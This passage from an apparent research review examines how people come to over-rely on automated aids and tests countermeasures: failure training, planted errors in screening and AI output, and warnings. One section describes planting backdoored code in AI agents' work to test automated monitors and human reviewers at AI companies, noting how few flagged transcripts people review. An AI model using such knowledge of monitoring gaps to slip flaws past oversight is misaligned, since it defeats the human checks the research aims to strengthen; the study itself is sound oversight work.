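An earlier experiment suggests that many failures do not help more than one, at least when people have to notice the failures by themselves. Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993), in *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, had 40 people fly a simple simulator on a personal computer for four half-hour sessions. The participants steered by hand and managed the fuel while an automated routine monitored the aircraft's systems for malfunctions. They were supposed to catch any malfunction the routine missed.

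For some participants, the routine's reliability was constant, and it detected either 14 or 9 of every 16 malfunctions. For others, it switched between these two levels every ten minutes. Participants detected 82% of the routine's failures when its reliability varied, but only 33% when it stayed constant. The difference emerged after about 20 minutes.

The number of failures is unlikely to explain this. The routine with constantly low reliability missed seven malfunctions every ten minutes, more than the varying routine missed on average, yet people detected malfunctions poorly with both this routine and the one with constantly high reliability. A change in reliability may itself be noticeable and prompt people to look again at something they had stopped attending to.

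It may also matter whether people find out about the failures. In AutoCAMS, a wrong repair leaves the alarm on, so everyone who followed AFIRA's early false diagnosis soon learned it was wrong. A participant in the flight simulator who overlooked a malfunction may never have known about it. Someone can therefore work with a very unreliable aid for an hour and notice few of its failures.

When monitoring was the participants' only task, they detected failures very efficiently, and the routine's reliability made no difference. So they could spot the failures but stopped looking when they had other things to do. Failure training that lets trainees concentrate only on checking the aid would therefore leave out the conditions in which people usually stop checking.

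In most real jobs, failures are much rarer than in this experiment. Molloy and Parasuraman (1996) came closer to real conditions in *Monitoring an Automated System for a Single Failure*, where the automation failed only once in a session. Many participants missed the failure, and they were more likely to miss it late in the session than early.

This seems to conflict with the Berlin result, where a longer run of correct diagnoses did not lead to more errors, but the tasks differed. In Berlin, an alarm drew the students' attention to every case, and the experiment tested how well they checked it. Molloy and Parasuraman's participants had to notice a problem without any alert. People's watchfulness while the automation is silent may decline faster than their habit of checking what it reports. If so, operators would need fresh experience of misses more often than of false diagnoses, but no experiment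 has compared the two directly.

### Is it wrong to check less?

Neville Moray, an engineering psychologist, and Toshiyuki Inagaki argued in *Attention and Complacency* (2000) that results like these don't prove complacency. Operators usually have several things to watch, so a sensible operator looks most often at the ones most likely to need attention. A very reliable system rarely needs checking, so even an operator who divides attention well will sometimes miss one of its rare failures. To show that someone was complacent, an experimenter has to work out how often they should have checked the system and show that they checked it less often.

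The objection has some merit against the experiment by Parasuraman and colleagues, because their participants had two other tasks and the detection rates alone don't show how much attention each task deserved. But a sensible operator would surely have closely watched a routine that missed seven of every 16 malfunctions.

The Berlin group answers Moray with the verification score, which sets a standard in advance and counts only a failure to open the necessary readings as complacency. By this standard, some behavior that looks increasingly careless is efficient. In the 2012 article, Manzey and colleagues distinguish the necessary readings from a wider set that is useful but not essential. Over three blocks of work with a correct aid, students in the first experiment opened fewer and fewer of the useful readings as they learned what they could safely skip, but they consistently opened 93.5%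 of the necessary ones.

But this standard only establishes what a complete check consists of. It takes for granted that every diagnosis deserves one, which is the very thing Moray questioned. Whether a check is worthwhile depends on what it costs and what it can prevent. A person should check when

probability that the aid is wrong × loss if the error gets through > cost of checking

Suppose a check takes one minute, and an error that gets through causes 30 minutes of extra work. Checking then saves time overall if the aid is wrong more than once in 30 cases. If it is wrong once in 1,000 cases, a one-minute check prevents an average of about two seconds of extra work, so an operator who accepts the aid's advice without checking it is behaving sensibly.

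The rule assumes that a check always catches the error. If checks catch only half the errors, they are half as valuable, and the aid has to be wrong twice as often before checking is worth the effort. People who check but don't notice the error spend the same effort and gain nothing.

Moray's argument therefore holds for many everyday uses of automation. It is weakest when failures are rare but very harmful. Suppose an aid is wrong once in 1,000 cases, and the harm from a missed error is 10,000 times the burden of a check. The expected benefit of each check is then ten times its burden. But an operator who handles 200 cases a year has an 82% chance of seeing no failure in a given year. The operator can then apply the rule correctly to a misleading sample and wrongly conclude that the aid never fails and checking is a waste of time. A simulated failure can correct this by providing an experience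 that the job is unlikely to provide in time.

### How success dilutes the lesson

The same rule shows how the effect of training might wear off. In a hypothetical example, a trainee sees ten cases in training, two of which the aid gets wrong, and then sees only correct ones at work. The trainee gives every case equal weight when estimating how often the aid fails. With a one-minute check and a 30-minute loss, the calculation changes as follows.

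| Cases seen so far | Failures seen | Estimated failure rate | Expected saving from a check | Worth a minute? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 (end of training) | 2 | 20% | 6 minutes | Yes |
| 60 | 2 | 3.3% | 1 minute | Break-even |
| 110 | 2 | 1.8% | about 0.5 minutes | No |

After 50 correct cases at work, checking only just seems worth the effort, and after 100 it no longer does. An operator who handles 20 cases a day would reach that point within a week.

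The effect of the same training lasts longer when an error would waste more time. If an error wastes ten hours rather than 30 minutes, a check after 100 correct cases still seems to save about 11 minutes, and the operator has reason to keep checking until they have seen 1,200 cases in all. In this model, checking remains worthwhile while the estimated failure rate is above the time a check takes divided by the time an error wastes. That threshold is about one failure in 30 cases for the 30-minute loss and one in 600 for the ten-hour loss. How often failures must occur therefore depends on how much time an error would waste in the job concerned.

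People probably don't keep count like this. In the experiment by Reichenbach and colleagues, the failure rate in the working session had fallen to one in 21 by the end of the long run of correct diagnoses, and students were still opening nearly all the necessary readings. A surprising failure may count for far more than one case among many. But 20 correct diagnoses are too few to show whether the effect lasts or slowly fades as correct diagnoses accumulate.

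If training includes too many failures, trainees may come to rely on the aid too little. In their 1997 review of how people use automation, Parasuraman and Riley treated both misuse (over-reliance) and disuse (neglecting automation that would help) as problems.

In AutoCAMS, for example, students working without an aid diagnosed about 91% of faults correctly. A trainee whose aid was right in only eight of ten cases could reasonably conclude that it is better to ignore it. But if the aid is right 99% of the time at work, a trainee who ignores it will make about nine errors in every 100 cases instead of one.

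How often this happens is uncertain, since the students in the W/PANES experiment underrated their aid and still relied on it too much. Even so, a trainer who puts two failures into an hour should tell trainees that this is far more than they will meet at work, and give them the real rate if it is known. The exercise is meant to show them what a failure looks like and how to catch it, and is a very poor guide to how often to expect one.

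### Failures that people expect

Trainees who know that a failure is coming may learn to handle it without learning to notice it. Airlines have long faced this problem, because pilots regularly practise emergencies in simulators, often as a fixed routine.

In *The Effectiveness of Airline Pilot Training for Abnormal Events*, Casner, Geven and Williams (2013) tested 18 airline pilots on three events that are a standard part of periodic training: a stall, wind shear near the ground and an engine failure on take-off. Each pilot faced the events both in the form familiar from training and less predictably, as they might occur on a real flight. The pilots responded correctly and in much the same way to the familiar form, but when the events came unexpectedly, their responses were slower and less appropriate, and varied widely between pilots.

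A PsyPost article on an eye-tracking study of how unexpected events can disrupt a pilot's scan of the instruments describes a similar result. When the pilots expected a stall, they all lowered the nose, as they should, and none pulled back the throttle. In an unexpected stall, some pulled back the throttle after hearing the warning horn, and some failed to lower the nose.

Recordings of the pilots' eye movements suggest two different problems. Pilots who pulled back the throttle had spent longer looking at the flight instruments, so they may have realised that something was wrong but misjudged what it was. Those who did not lower the nose had spent much less time on the altimeter and the vertical speed indicator, and may not have noticed a problem at first. In AutoCAMS, by contrast, the students who caught the false diagnosis took longer over each reading.

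EASA, the European Union's aviation safety regulator, warns that startled pilots may abandon well-learned procedures and do the first thing that comes to mind. Real surprises could have stronger effects than the experiments suggest because, as Sharma and Ganuthula point out, participants in simulator studies anticipate unexpected events.

None of these pilots was checking a decision aid, so the comparison with automation bias is indirect. But it suggests that predictable drills would work particularly badly as failure training. An engine-failure drill at least gives the pilot practice at the right response, which takes skill. With a false diagnosis, the hard part is often recognising that it is false, and an operator who already knows that the next diagnosis will be wrong gets no practice at that.

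Varied and unannounced practice seems to prepare people better. Ten airline pilots practised engine and rudder failures in mixed order, without knowing which would come first, while ten others practised them in a predictable sequence. The mixed-order group took longer to identify the failures during practice but did better in a later surprise test that combined both. The groups did not differ significantly in another surprise test, which used a faulty airspeed reading that neither had practised. As with the training on AFIRA's misses and false diagnoses, the benefit did not extend to a different kind of failure.

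An instructor watching the practice sessions might well have preferred the predictable version, because its pilots identified what had gone wrong more quickly. So a good score at the end of failure training is weak evidence that the trainee will cope at work. A better test would be an unexpected failure on an ordinary day, some time after the course.

### From hours to months

The longest delay in these experiments on failure training was one week, between training and test in Sauer, Chavaillaz and Wastell's 2016 study. In the Berlin experiment with 88 students, about two hours passed between the early failure and the critical one. At work, the next failure may come months later, after thousands of correct results. Manzey and colleagues acknowledge that such effects usually develop over months and years, but that a laboratory has to compress them into a few hours. They add that it is difficult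 to assess how this affected the strength of their results.

In the six months after a failure in real work, an operator sees the aid give more correct outputs than in a two-hour experimental session, has more time to forget the failure, and may also forget how to verify the aid's output by hand. But the operator also has more opportunities to make checking a routine. The experiments give no basis for predicting which of these will matter most, so any fixed interval for refresher training is largely a guess. An organisation could do better by recording what its staff check in the weeks and months after training, and repeating the training when checking declines. It could also insert known errors into live work, which would shorten the interval between failures and show whether people catch them.

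## Can planted failures keep people alert during real work?

Planted failures are known errors added to the work without being marked. In laboratory searches, they help people find rare targets, but mostly targets that resemble the planted ones. The case for using them to measure performance is stronger, because an organisation that knows where the errors are can count how many its staff catch.

Nearly all the evidence comes from people searching images for a weapon, a tumour or a letter, usually without a decision aid. Checking AI output is similar when most of it is right, since the overseer has to find a few bad cases among many good ones. But finding a wrong sentence in a fluent paragraph may differ from spotting a gun in a suitcase, so the results are only a rough guide.

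### Why people miss what is rare

In 2005, Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues had people search imitation baggage X-rays and varied how often a target appeared. According to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*, people missed 7% of the targets when half the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. Psychologists call this rise in misses when targets are rare the low-prevalence effect.

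People might miss rare targets because they see them less well, or because they want more evidence before reporting one. Psychologists measure these separately, as sensitivity (how well someone tells targets from everything else) and criterion (how readily they say a target is there). *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, people became much readier to answer "absent", but their sensitivity did not reliably change. The true shift in criterion may be smaller than the average, because small studies tended to report the largest shifts.

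If rarity mainly makes people reluctant to report targets, a remedy that makes them more willing will help them find more real targets but also lead to more false alarms.

The effect seems to occur in real work too. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, added 100 mammograms to the normal workload of a hospital's breast screening service over nine months. Half showed cancer. The 14 radiologists had agreed to take part, but none reported recognising a planted case. They missed 30% of the planted cancers. Later, six of them read all 100 mammograms in a laboratory session, where half the cases showed cancer, and missed 12% of the cancers. Each of the 15 cancers missed in the clinic was found by at least one of the six, and seven were found by all six.

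The two settings differed in more than the frequency of cancer. Evans and colleagues argue that motivation can't explain the result, since radiologists should try harder when they think the patient is real. But nobody would be called back for further tests after a false alarm in the laboratory, and that alone could have made the radiologists more willing to report cancer. False alarms did rise from 20% to 27%, though that difference could be due to chance.

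### Bursts of frequent targets

In 2007, Wolfe and colleagues tried seven ways to counter people's tendency to miss rare targets, including having two people search together and forcing people to answer more slowly. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reports that only one of them, short bursts of frequent targets with feedback, improved the detection of rare targets.

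In an experiment described in *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* (Chen and Howe, 2016), people trained on 300 images, then searched 1,000 baggage images without learning whether their answers were right. Only 2% of the baggage images contained a target. Ten bursts of 40 images interrupted the search. Half the images in each burst contained a target, and people received feedback during the bursts. They then missed no larger a share of the rare targets than of the frequent ones, but false alarms also rose, and sensitivity stayed about the same.

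The bursts added 400 images, with 200 planted targets, to a job of 1,000 images to help people find 20 real targets. According to Chen and Howe, the effect wears off within a few dozen images, so a burst in the morning would do little to help people that afternoon. Two later experiments were more encouraging, because bursts also raised sensitivity among airport screeners and among cytologists, who examine cells for signs of cancer.

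Planted targets can also be spread through the work. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) compared the two approaches in 102 students who searched for a T among Ls. In each condition, the students saw 250 ordinary images, 10% of which contained a T, and 50 extra images with feedback. Both approaches improved detection of Ts in the ordinary images by a similar amount, and false alarms stayed very rare.

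The benefit depended heavily on what the researchers planted. In a second experiment, students searched for either a T or an O. When all the planted targets were the same letter, students found more real targets of that letter but no more of the other. When a letter made up a fifth of the planted targets, students found slightly more real targets of that letter.

Eye-tracking in a third experiment suggests why. Students found 75.6% of the real targets with planting and 68.0% without it. With planting, they looked earlier at letters that resembled the frequently planted target, but they didn't examine more of the letters before giving up.

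This agrees with the AutoCAMS training experiments, in which students who had practised with missed alarms were no better at catching false diagnoses. An overseer who often sees planted arithmetic errors may get better at spotting wrong sums but not invented quotations. The benefit may extend across fairly broad categories, though. In Wolfe's 2007 experiments, frequent examples of one tool helped people find a different, rare tool, but putting a water bottle in 44% of the images did not help people find guns.

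Feedback can help or harm, depending on which cases it covers. Caruso and colleagues found a larger low-prevalence effect in experiments that gave feedback after every image, probably because nearly every message confirmed that there had been nothing to find. In Wolfe's experiment, people received feedback only in the bursts, when targets were common. Workplaces would also tend to give feedback mainly on planted cases, since those are often the only ones with answers known in advance.

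In their last experiment, Becker and colleagues found that planting targets helped even without feedback, though only for the frequently planted letter. They still recommend feedback, partly because students missed about 30% of the planted targets, and unnoticed targets can't make targets seem more common.

### Fictional weapons in real luggage

Airports use a version of this method called threat image projection. *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* and Becker and colleagues describe the main steps:

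1. A machine X-rays a passenger's bag, and software adds a pre-recorded image of a threat, such as a gun or a bomb, to the picture.
2. The screener examines the combined picture and decides whether the bag contains a threat.
3. If the screener reports the planted threat, a message immediately explains that it was fictional.
4. The system records the response. In the United States, screeners whose monthly performance falls below a set standard have to take remedial training.

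The screener still has to decide what to do with the bag after the message appears, because a bag with a fictional gun in its picture could also contain a real knife.

The system is meant to make threats less rare and to give screeners feedback they almost never get from real threats. It also measures their performance. There is much less evidence that it improves detection of real weapons. Becker and colleagues cite a report that airports using the system detected more threats than airports without it, and that screeners found the work more engaging. But airports that adopted it may also have had better machines or training. Because the performance data are classified, outside researchers can't easily settle the question.

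The laboratory results give some reason to expect a benefit if the planted threats resemble real ones. Becker and colleagues doubt that frequent planting could cover every form a threat might take. Planting only handguns might do little to help screeners detect an unusual bomb, although planting several kinds of weapon could perhaps make them more alert to weapons in general.

### Planted errors in AI output

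Researchers have used planted errors to measure how well people review AI output. In *EduPanel*, Dong, Lin and Lee (2026) tested 12 experts on an AI system that grades teaching videos. The experts first scored 12 videos on ten criteria without help. They then saw the AI's scores and explanations, rated how far they agreed, and could revise their own scores. The researchers had changed some of the AI's scores by at least two points on a five-point scale. They told the experts that the AI could be wrong, but did not mention the planted errors.

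The experts disagreed with 44% of the 26 planted errors and wrongly rejected 10% of the correct outputs. They caught 29% of the errors that were two points off, 41% of those three points off and 55% of those four points off. This was a relatively favourable test, because the experts had already watched each video and formed their own opinion. Someone who sees the AI's answer first might well catch fewer errors.

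Planting usable errors proved difficult even in a small study, because each error needs a right answer that the overseer could reasonably reach. Dong and colleagues altered 34 scores but discarded eight, either because the experts had no clear consensus or because finding the error required outside knowledge.

This would be a particular problem in content moderation. A company could add posts with known verdicts to a moderator's queue, but moderators can reasonably disagree about whether a joke counts as harassment. If the verdict is doubtful, a "missed" error may only show that the moderator disagrees with whoever chose the verdict.

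Code review is more promising, because a planted flaw can have effects that anyone can demonstrate. In *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies*, Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues (2026) propose planting flaws, such as a code change with a hidden backdoor, in the work of AI agents that do research inside AI companies. The companies would then report how many of the flaws get past both the automated monitors and the human reviewers. Their organisation, Apollo Research, has tested automated monitors at Anthropic and OpenAI by planting failures in records of real agent activity. Pistillo and colleagues say nobody has yet run, or at least published, a comparable test of the people who review what those monitors flag.

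A company learns different things from planted flaws depending on where it plants them. Pistillo and colleagues report that Anthropic's monitors flag roughly 100,000 transcripts a week and that people review about 50 of them. Flaws spread across all agent activity would test the whole system, but hardly any would reach a person. To measure how well the reviewers catch flaws, the company would also have to plant some among those 50.

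The planted flaws should also resemble the mistakes AI agents really make. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026), Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues had 12 people supervise an AI agent that operated a web browser. One task was to work out how much a family would save by buying annual aquarium passes, and ten of 12 completed attempts ended with a wrong result. In a later part of the research, people who accepted wrong answers often justified them by pointing to the agent's reasonable-looking process. A single wrong price in an otherwise sensible calculation would therefore be a better planted error than an obviously absurd one, which would not test this weakness.

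In medical imaging, Evans and colleagues showed that hospitals can plant cases in live work, and suggested doing so routinely to audit performance. They did not test whether this makes radiologists more alert. Chen and Howe tested planted targets in the laboratory, using simple images and volunteers who were not radiologists. They compared one reader who saw many planted targets with the Australian practice of having two people read every mammogram. The single reader tended to find more targets but also to raise more false alarms, with no convincing gain in sensitivity. Chen and Howe therefore could not recommend a clinical trial. But their comparison was a demanding one, since the planted targets had to improve performance more than a second reader would.

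### What a catch rate can tell

Suppose an overseer has to check 10,000 AI outputs, ten of which contain real errors. The organisation adds 100 outputs with planted errors, and the overseer catches 80 of them.

catch rate = 80 ÷ 100 = 80%

margin of error = 1.96 × √(0.8 × 0.2 ÷ 100) ≈ 8 percentage points

The overseer's long-run catch rate for errors like the planted ones is therefore probably between 72% and 88%. The factor 1.96 gives a range that would contain the true rate in about 95% of such tests. If the overseer had caught eight of only ten planted errors, the margin would be about 25 points, too wide to tell a careful overseer from a careless one.

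If the same rate applied to the real errors, the overseer would catch about eight of the ten. With so few errors, the number caught can vary a good deal by chance. An overseer with an 80% chance of catching each error would still miss four or more about one time in eight.

The margin of error accounts only for chance, not for any difference in how hard planted and real errors are to find. For example, an overseer might catch 95% of obvious errors and 20% of subtle ones, while the organisation plants mostly obvious ones because they are easier to invent.

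| | Obvious | Subtle | Expected catches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planted errors | 80, of which 76 caught | 20, of which 4 caught | 80 of 100 (80%) |
| Real errors | 5, of which 4.75 caught | 5, of which 1 caught | 5.75 of 10 (about 58%) |

The catch rate for real errors is about 58%, well below the range of 72% to 88%. Planting 1,000 errors in the same proportions would narrow the margin of error around the same misleading figure. An estimate could easily mislead in this way, since the experts' catch rate in the EduPanel results nearly doubled between the smallest planted errors and the largest.

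An organisation can reduce the problem by copying its planted errors from real ones it discovered later and reporting a separate catch rate for each kind. It still can't plant a kind of error that nobody has thought of. People may also behave differently if they suspect a test, so Pistillo and colleagues expect such tests to overstate how often people catch real errors.

Keeping people alert would probably take far more planted errors than measuring them does. In the example, 100 planted errors raise the share of outputs containing an error from 0.1% to 1.1%. Evans and colleagues raised the share of cases with cancer at their hospital from about 0.3% to 1%, and thought this change was too small to affect the radiologists' performance. In the first experiment by Becker and colleagues, planting raised the share of images with a target from 10% to 25%. The organisation in the example would have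 to plant 1,100 errors to reach even 10%.

### Costs and safeguards

The most serious danger is that a planted error affects a real decision. A fictional gun exists only on the screener's display, but a planted backdoor that a reviewer approves could end up in working software. Evans and colleagues gave their planted mammograms invented names and numbers and blocked them from official interpretation. For AI output, the organisation needs to keep a separate record of every planted error and automatically block the item containing it, even if the overseer approves it. If it can't guarantee this, it should plant errors only in copies of the work.

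Planted cases also take time, because they add to the number of cases and can make people slower to check each one. To raise the share of images with a target from 4% to 44%, Chen and Howe had to add about five planted images for every seven ordinary ones. In their first experiment, people working with planted targets took an average of 22.8 seconds to declare an image clear, compared with 13.5 seconds without them. If an organisation only wants to measure performance, a small random sample over several months takes much less time.

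False alarms may be a bigger problem than either. If the overseer in the example wrongly rejected 10% of correct outputs, as the EduPanel experts did, they would reject about 1,000 correct outputs while catching at most ten real errors. Planting failures could make this worse. If it changed the overseer's performance as much as the move from clinic to laboratory changed the radiologists', the overseer would catch about two more of the ten real errors but wrongly reject about 700 more correct outputs. That could be worthwhile if a missed error may kill someone and a second check takes a minute, but hardly for routine paperwork. An organisation should therefore count wrong rejections as well as catches, since an overseer could catch every error by rejecting everything.

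Planting errors also fails if people learn to recognise the fakes, because they can then watch for those and relax otherwise. This is likely if the organisation reuses a small set of errors, formats them differently from real cases, or plants them at the same time each day. The organisation can replace the errors regularly and occasionally ask overseers which cases they thought were planted. If they guess much better than chance, their catch rate on planted errors is a poor measure of how well they catch real ones.

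Finally, planted errors can damage trust in the employer and in the AI system. People who discover a secret test may feel their employer is trying to trap them. But the programme itself doesn't have to be secret. Evans and colleagues obtained the radiologists' written consent beforehand, and Chen and Howe told their volunteers about the planted targets because a clinic could not deceive its radiologists. In both studies, participants could know that some cases were planted without knowing which ones. Staff will also want to know whether anyone will use their catch rates to judge them individually.

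Planted errors can lead overseers to rely too little on the AI system, just as too many failures in training can. Telling overseers about each planted error soon after they make their decision corrects this and gives them the feedback that Becker and colleagues recommend.

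## Is it enough to warn people or remind them that they are responsible?

Warning people about over-reliance helps a little, mainly with one kind of error. Students who heard how people go wrong with decision aids followed fewer of the aid's wrong directives but missed just as many events that it did not announce. Telling people they are responsible for a decision seems to do even less.

Instruction is worth testing because a warning takes about a minute to read, whereas failure training requires hours and a simulator, and planted errors require staff time and careful record-keeping. Everyone who followed a false diagnosis in the Berlin experiments had been told that the aid could fail, so that statement alone is clearly not enough, but a better instruction might do more.

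### Permission, command and explanation

Skitka's report to NASA describes a second experiment with W/PANES, the simulated flying task with an imperfect aid. Of the 144 students, 48 worked alone and 96 in pairs. As in the first experiment, the aid missed six events and gave six wrong directives, and the students were told beforehand that it could fail but that the gauges and map were always right.

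The rest of the instruction came in three versions:

- **Permission:** students heard that they could check the aid's directives against the gauges and the map.
- **Command:** students heard that they must check every directive.
- **Command with explanation:** students heard the same command, and also that people tend to rely too much on decision aids. The experimenters described omission and commission errors and how to prevent them, which included watching the instruments while the aid was silent.

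For half the students, the word "Verify" also appeared on the screen with every directive.

| Instruction | Wrong directives followed, out of six |
|---|---|
| Permission | 3.84 |
| Command | 3.31 |
| Command with explanation | 2.59 |

Students who only had permission to check did about as badly as the aided students in the first experiment (3.92). Those who heard the explanation followed the aid's wrong advice about a third less often, but still did so more than 40% of the time.

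The result is probably weaker than reported. Skitka gives a test statistic (F = 12.80) that would make chance a very unlikely explanation, but it doesn't match the averages and standard deviations printed with it. Assuming each version went to a third of the 96 individuals and pairs, those figures give an F of about 3.8. Chance alone would produce differences that large about 3% of the time.

Skitka reported that the command worked better with an explanation and had no effect alone. On the recalculated figures, however, only the difference between permission and command with explanation is statistically significant. The average for the command alone lies between the other two, so the command may have helped somewhat. The experiment shows fairly well that the fullest instruction is better than the weakest, but not how much of the benefit came from the explanation.

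No version reduced omission errors, which averaged 1.85 out of six. The students who heard the explanation knew they should keep watching the instruments, but they had no more attention to spare for it. They could check a directive when it appeared, but to notice an event the automation had missed, they had to keep watching the gauges and the map while steering.

The "Verify" prompt made no significant difference to either kind of error. It could hardly have prevented omissions, because it appeared only when the aid announced something. It also appeared with both right and wrong directives, so it didn't help students tell which ones to check. A prompt that appeared only with doubtful directives might work better, but this would require a way to detect when the aid was likely to be wrong.

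### A second person

Pairs made about as many errors of both kinds as students working alone. In each pair, the pilot steered and pressed all the buttons. The co-pilot helped watch for events and worked through multiplication problems, which stood in for a real co-pilot's other duties. The experimenters told both that they were responsible for monitoring.

Two independent observers should do much better than one. If each misses 1.85 of six events, or about 31%, both will miss the same event only about 10% of the time, or 0.6 of the six. With 48 pairs and 48 individuals, the experiment would very probably have detected an improvement of that size.

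The pairs may have fallen short because each member left some of the watching to the other. The multiplication problems may also have kept the co-pilot too busy to help. In either case, telling both people they were responsible did not make them watch as two independent observers would.

### Did training work or not?

In a related study published in 2001, Mosier, Skitka, Dunbar and McDonnell tested 48 airline pilots in a simulator to see whether training about automation bias or a display that prompted them to verify automated information would help. The study found no effect of either. The best predictors of how well pilots did were their performance on a control flight and the importance of the event.

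Skitka notes that the pilot study used only two-person crews. It therefore shows that automation bias occurs in crews, but without a comparable group of pilots flying alone, it cannot show whether a second pilot reduces the bias.

The pilots also faced a false engine-fire warning. Many later remembered other signs of fire that had never appeared. Mosier's group had already seen this in pilots flying alone and called it "phantom memory". The two crews that left the engine running knew that nothing else pointed to a fire. Mosier, Fischer and Orasanu (2012), in *Addressing the Challenges in NextGen Decision Making*, cite phantom memory as an example of how experience can lead pilots to see what they expect to see. An instruction to check for confirming evidence is little help to someone who already believes they have seen it.

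In the student study, training about automation bias reduced commission errors but not omission errors, according to both Skitka's report and the journal article on the same experiment, *Automation bias and errors* (2000). Parasuraman and Manzey were therefore wrong to write in their 2010 review that training had no effect on the students, though they were right that it had none in the pilot study.

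The confusion may come from the word "training", which Skitka uses for all three versions of the instruction. The report attributes a reduction in errors to training about the two kinds of error, but the same sentence lists "explicit training to verify automated directives" among the measures that had no effect. A reader could easily take this to mean that training in general doesn't work. The review's statement is correct for omission errors and, at least by Skitka's analysis, for the command alone.

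The two studies may not conflict either. The 48 pilots formed only 24 crews. Even if half the crews had received the training and half had not, a benefit as large as the students' would have gone undetected about two times in three, assuming that performance varied as much between crews as between students. So the study of pilots is weak evidence that training doesn't work on professionals.

Airline pilots may also benefit less than students. The students learned the W/PANES task and the warning on the same day, whereas airline pilots have years of established habits, including taking fire warnings seriously. The pilots' performance on the control flight was linked to their performance on the later ones, which suggests that their established ways of working mattered more than anything they heard before the experiment.

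### Choosing job candidates with an AI score

*Check the box!* (2023) compared a warning about errors with a reminder of responsibility. Kupfer and colleagues asked 93 people, nearly all of them students, to imagine that they worked in human resources. For each of two jobs, they had up to ten minutes to choose five of ten applicants with the help of a dashboard that appeared to use AI.

The dashboard's opening page listed the applicants with an assessment of how well each suited the job. Participants could then open a page on each applicant's background, followed by more detailed pages on education, abilities and personality, and finally the transcript of a chatbot interview. They could also choose five people from the opening page without checking the other pages.

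The researchers planted three errors in each task. The dashboard overrated two applicants who lacked an essential qualification, and underrated another because it did not recognise an academic title. Participants could find these errors only by checking the background pages.

Everyone received the same general information about how to use the dashboard, and one group received nothing else. A second group also read that an algorithm had calculated the assessments, that similar systems had made errors, and that it was essential to check all relevant information before deciding. The third group read about Article 22 of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation, which gives people a right not to be subject to decisions based solely on automated processing. They also read that they were obliged to verify the assessments, were responsible for the selection, and would later answer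 questions about their reasoning.

Both longer texts therefore told people to check. The error warning gave a practical reason, that the assessments might be wrong, and the responsibility reminder gave a legal one.

| Average result | General information | Error warning | Responsibility reminder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detailed pages opened, first task | 8.3 | 15.2 | 10.5 |
| Seconds on chatbot transcripts, second task | 15 | 32 | 18 |
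| Right applicants chosen out of five, first task | 4.10 | 4.39 | 4.16 |
| Right applicants chosen out of five, second task | 4.46 | 4.39 | 4.19 |
| Own rating of decisions, out of five | 3.72 | 4.26 | 4.16 |

People who had read the error warning checked more than those given general information, but only on some measures. In the first task they opened nearly twice as many detailed pages, and in the second they opened more of the chatbot transcripts and spent longer on them. These differences were barely statistically significant, and Kupfer and colleagues compared the groups on many measures, which makes it more likely that some of the differences arose by chance.

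The extra effort in the second task was also largely misdirected, because it went to the transcripts, which did not reveal the planted errors. The background pages did reveal them, but the warned group spent slightly less time there than the group given general information (244 seconds against 285, not a significant difference). Advice to "check all relevant information" helps only people who can tell which information is relevant.

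The responsibility reminder had no significant effect on any measure of checking.

Kupfer and colleagues treated more checking as less automation bias, so their findings that the error warning increased checking and reduced the bias are the same result. They do not report how many people in each group chose the overrated applicants, which would have shown more directly whether people followed the dashboard when it was wrong.

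They also excluded four people who had worked unusually fast in both tasks. This is a reasonable way to remove participants who weren't trying, but people who accept an AI's scores without checking them also work fast, so the exclusions may have removed a few of the people the study was about.

Neither text significantly improved people's choices of applicants. The task left little room for improvement, since every group averaged more than four right choices out of five.

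The error warning may still have had a small benefit. In the first task, people who opened more of the detailed pages generally chose better applicants (a correlation of 0.49). If opening those pages improved their choices, the extra pages the warned group opened should have raised its score by about a quarter of an applicant. The warned group led by 0.29, but with about 30 people in each group, the lead needed to be about 0.4 to be statistically significant. In the second task, the warned group had no lead.

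People who had read the error warning rated their own decisions higher than those given general information rated theirs. Part of this difference may accurately reflect more checking rather than false confidence, because two of the four questions behind the rating asked whether people had considered all the information and whether they had accepted the dashboard's assessments unchecked.

The experiment also compared two ways of presenting the assessments. Half the participants saw a single percentage for each applicant, and half saw separate ratings for education, abilities and personality. Those who saw the single percentage spent less time on the opening page, where they had less to read, but otherwise checked about as much and chose about equally good applicants. Kupfer and colleagues recommend showing less condensed data to reduce automation bias and improve decisions, but their results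 give little support for this.

### Why the reminder may have failed

Participants may have felt responsible without any reminder. Kupfer and colleagues point out that people in experiments generally expect someone to evaluate them, so the group given general information may have been trying as hard as the group that read about the law. If so, a reminder could matter more in an ordinary office, where people feel less observed.

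The researchers asked participants whether they had checked the dashboard because they felt responsible under the data protection law. The group that had read about the law agreed more strongly (3.50 on a five-point scale, against 2.64 for the group given general information). But the other groups' instructions had not mentioned the law, so they had little reason to agree, however responsible they felt. The answers are therefore better evidence that people remembered the text than that it made them feel more responsible.

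The reminder also left out the information most relevant to the task, which was that similar systems had made errors. It told people to verify the assessments, but someone who thinks the assessments are probably right can take full responsibility for accepting them. The command to verify in Skitka's experiment had a similar weakness, because it did not explain how people come to follow an aid that is wrong.

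### What to put in an instruction

If an organisation is going to instruct staff anyway, it should explain how the system fails and how people tend to miss those failures, and name the evidence that would reveal an error. In the hiring task, for example, the instruction could have told people to compare each applicant's qualifications with the essential requirements before looking at the score. Kupfer and colleagues did not test such an instruction, but it would have directed people to the pages where the errors were visible.

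No instruction in these experiments made people better at noticing what the aid left out. An organisation that wants people to notice these omissions would do better to change the work, for instance by giving one person time to monitor without a second task.

It is also unclear how long an explanation would help, because participants in both Skitka's and Kupfer's experiments started work soon after receiving the instruction. Kupfer and colleagues suggest that companies regularly remind staff of possible errors, which is sensible if the effect fades. But a daily reminder could become as easy to ignore as the word "Verify".

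Research on other errors of judgement supports the same conclusion. Mosier, Fischer and Orasanu conclude from it that a warning alone does not remove a bias, while training that gives people feedback on their own decisions has had some success. They describe an approach in which people first see evidence of their own predictable mistakes, then learn about the bias behind them, and then practise a different way of deciding. Failure training could follow the same order, with the bias explained just after the trainee has followed a wrong directive.

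## Does having to answer for one's performance reduce errors?

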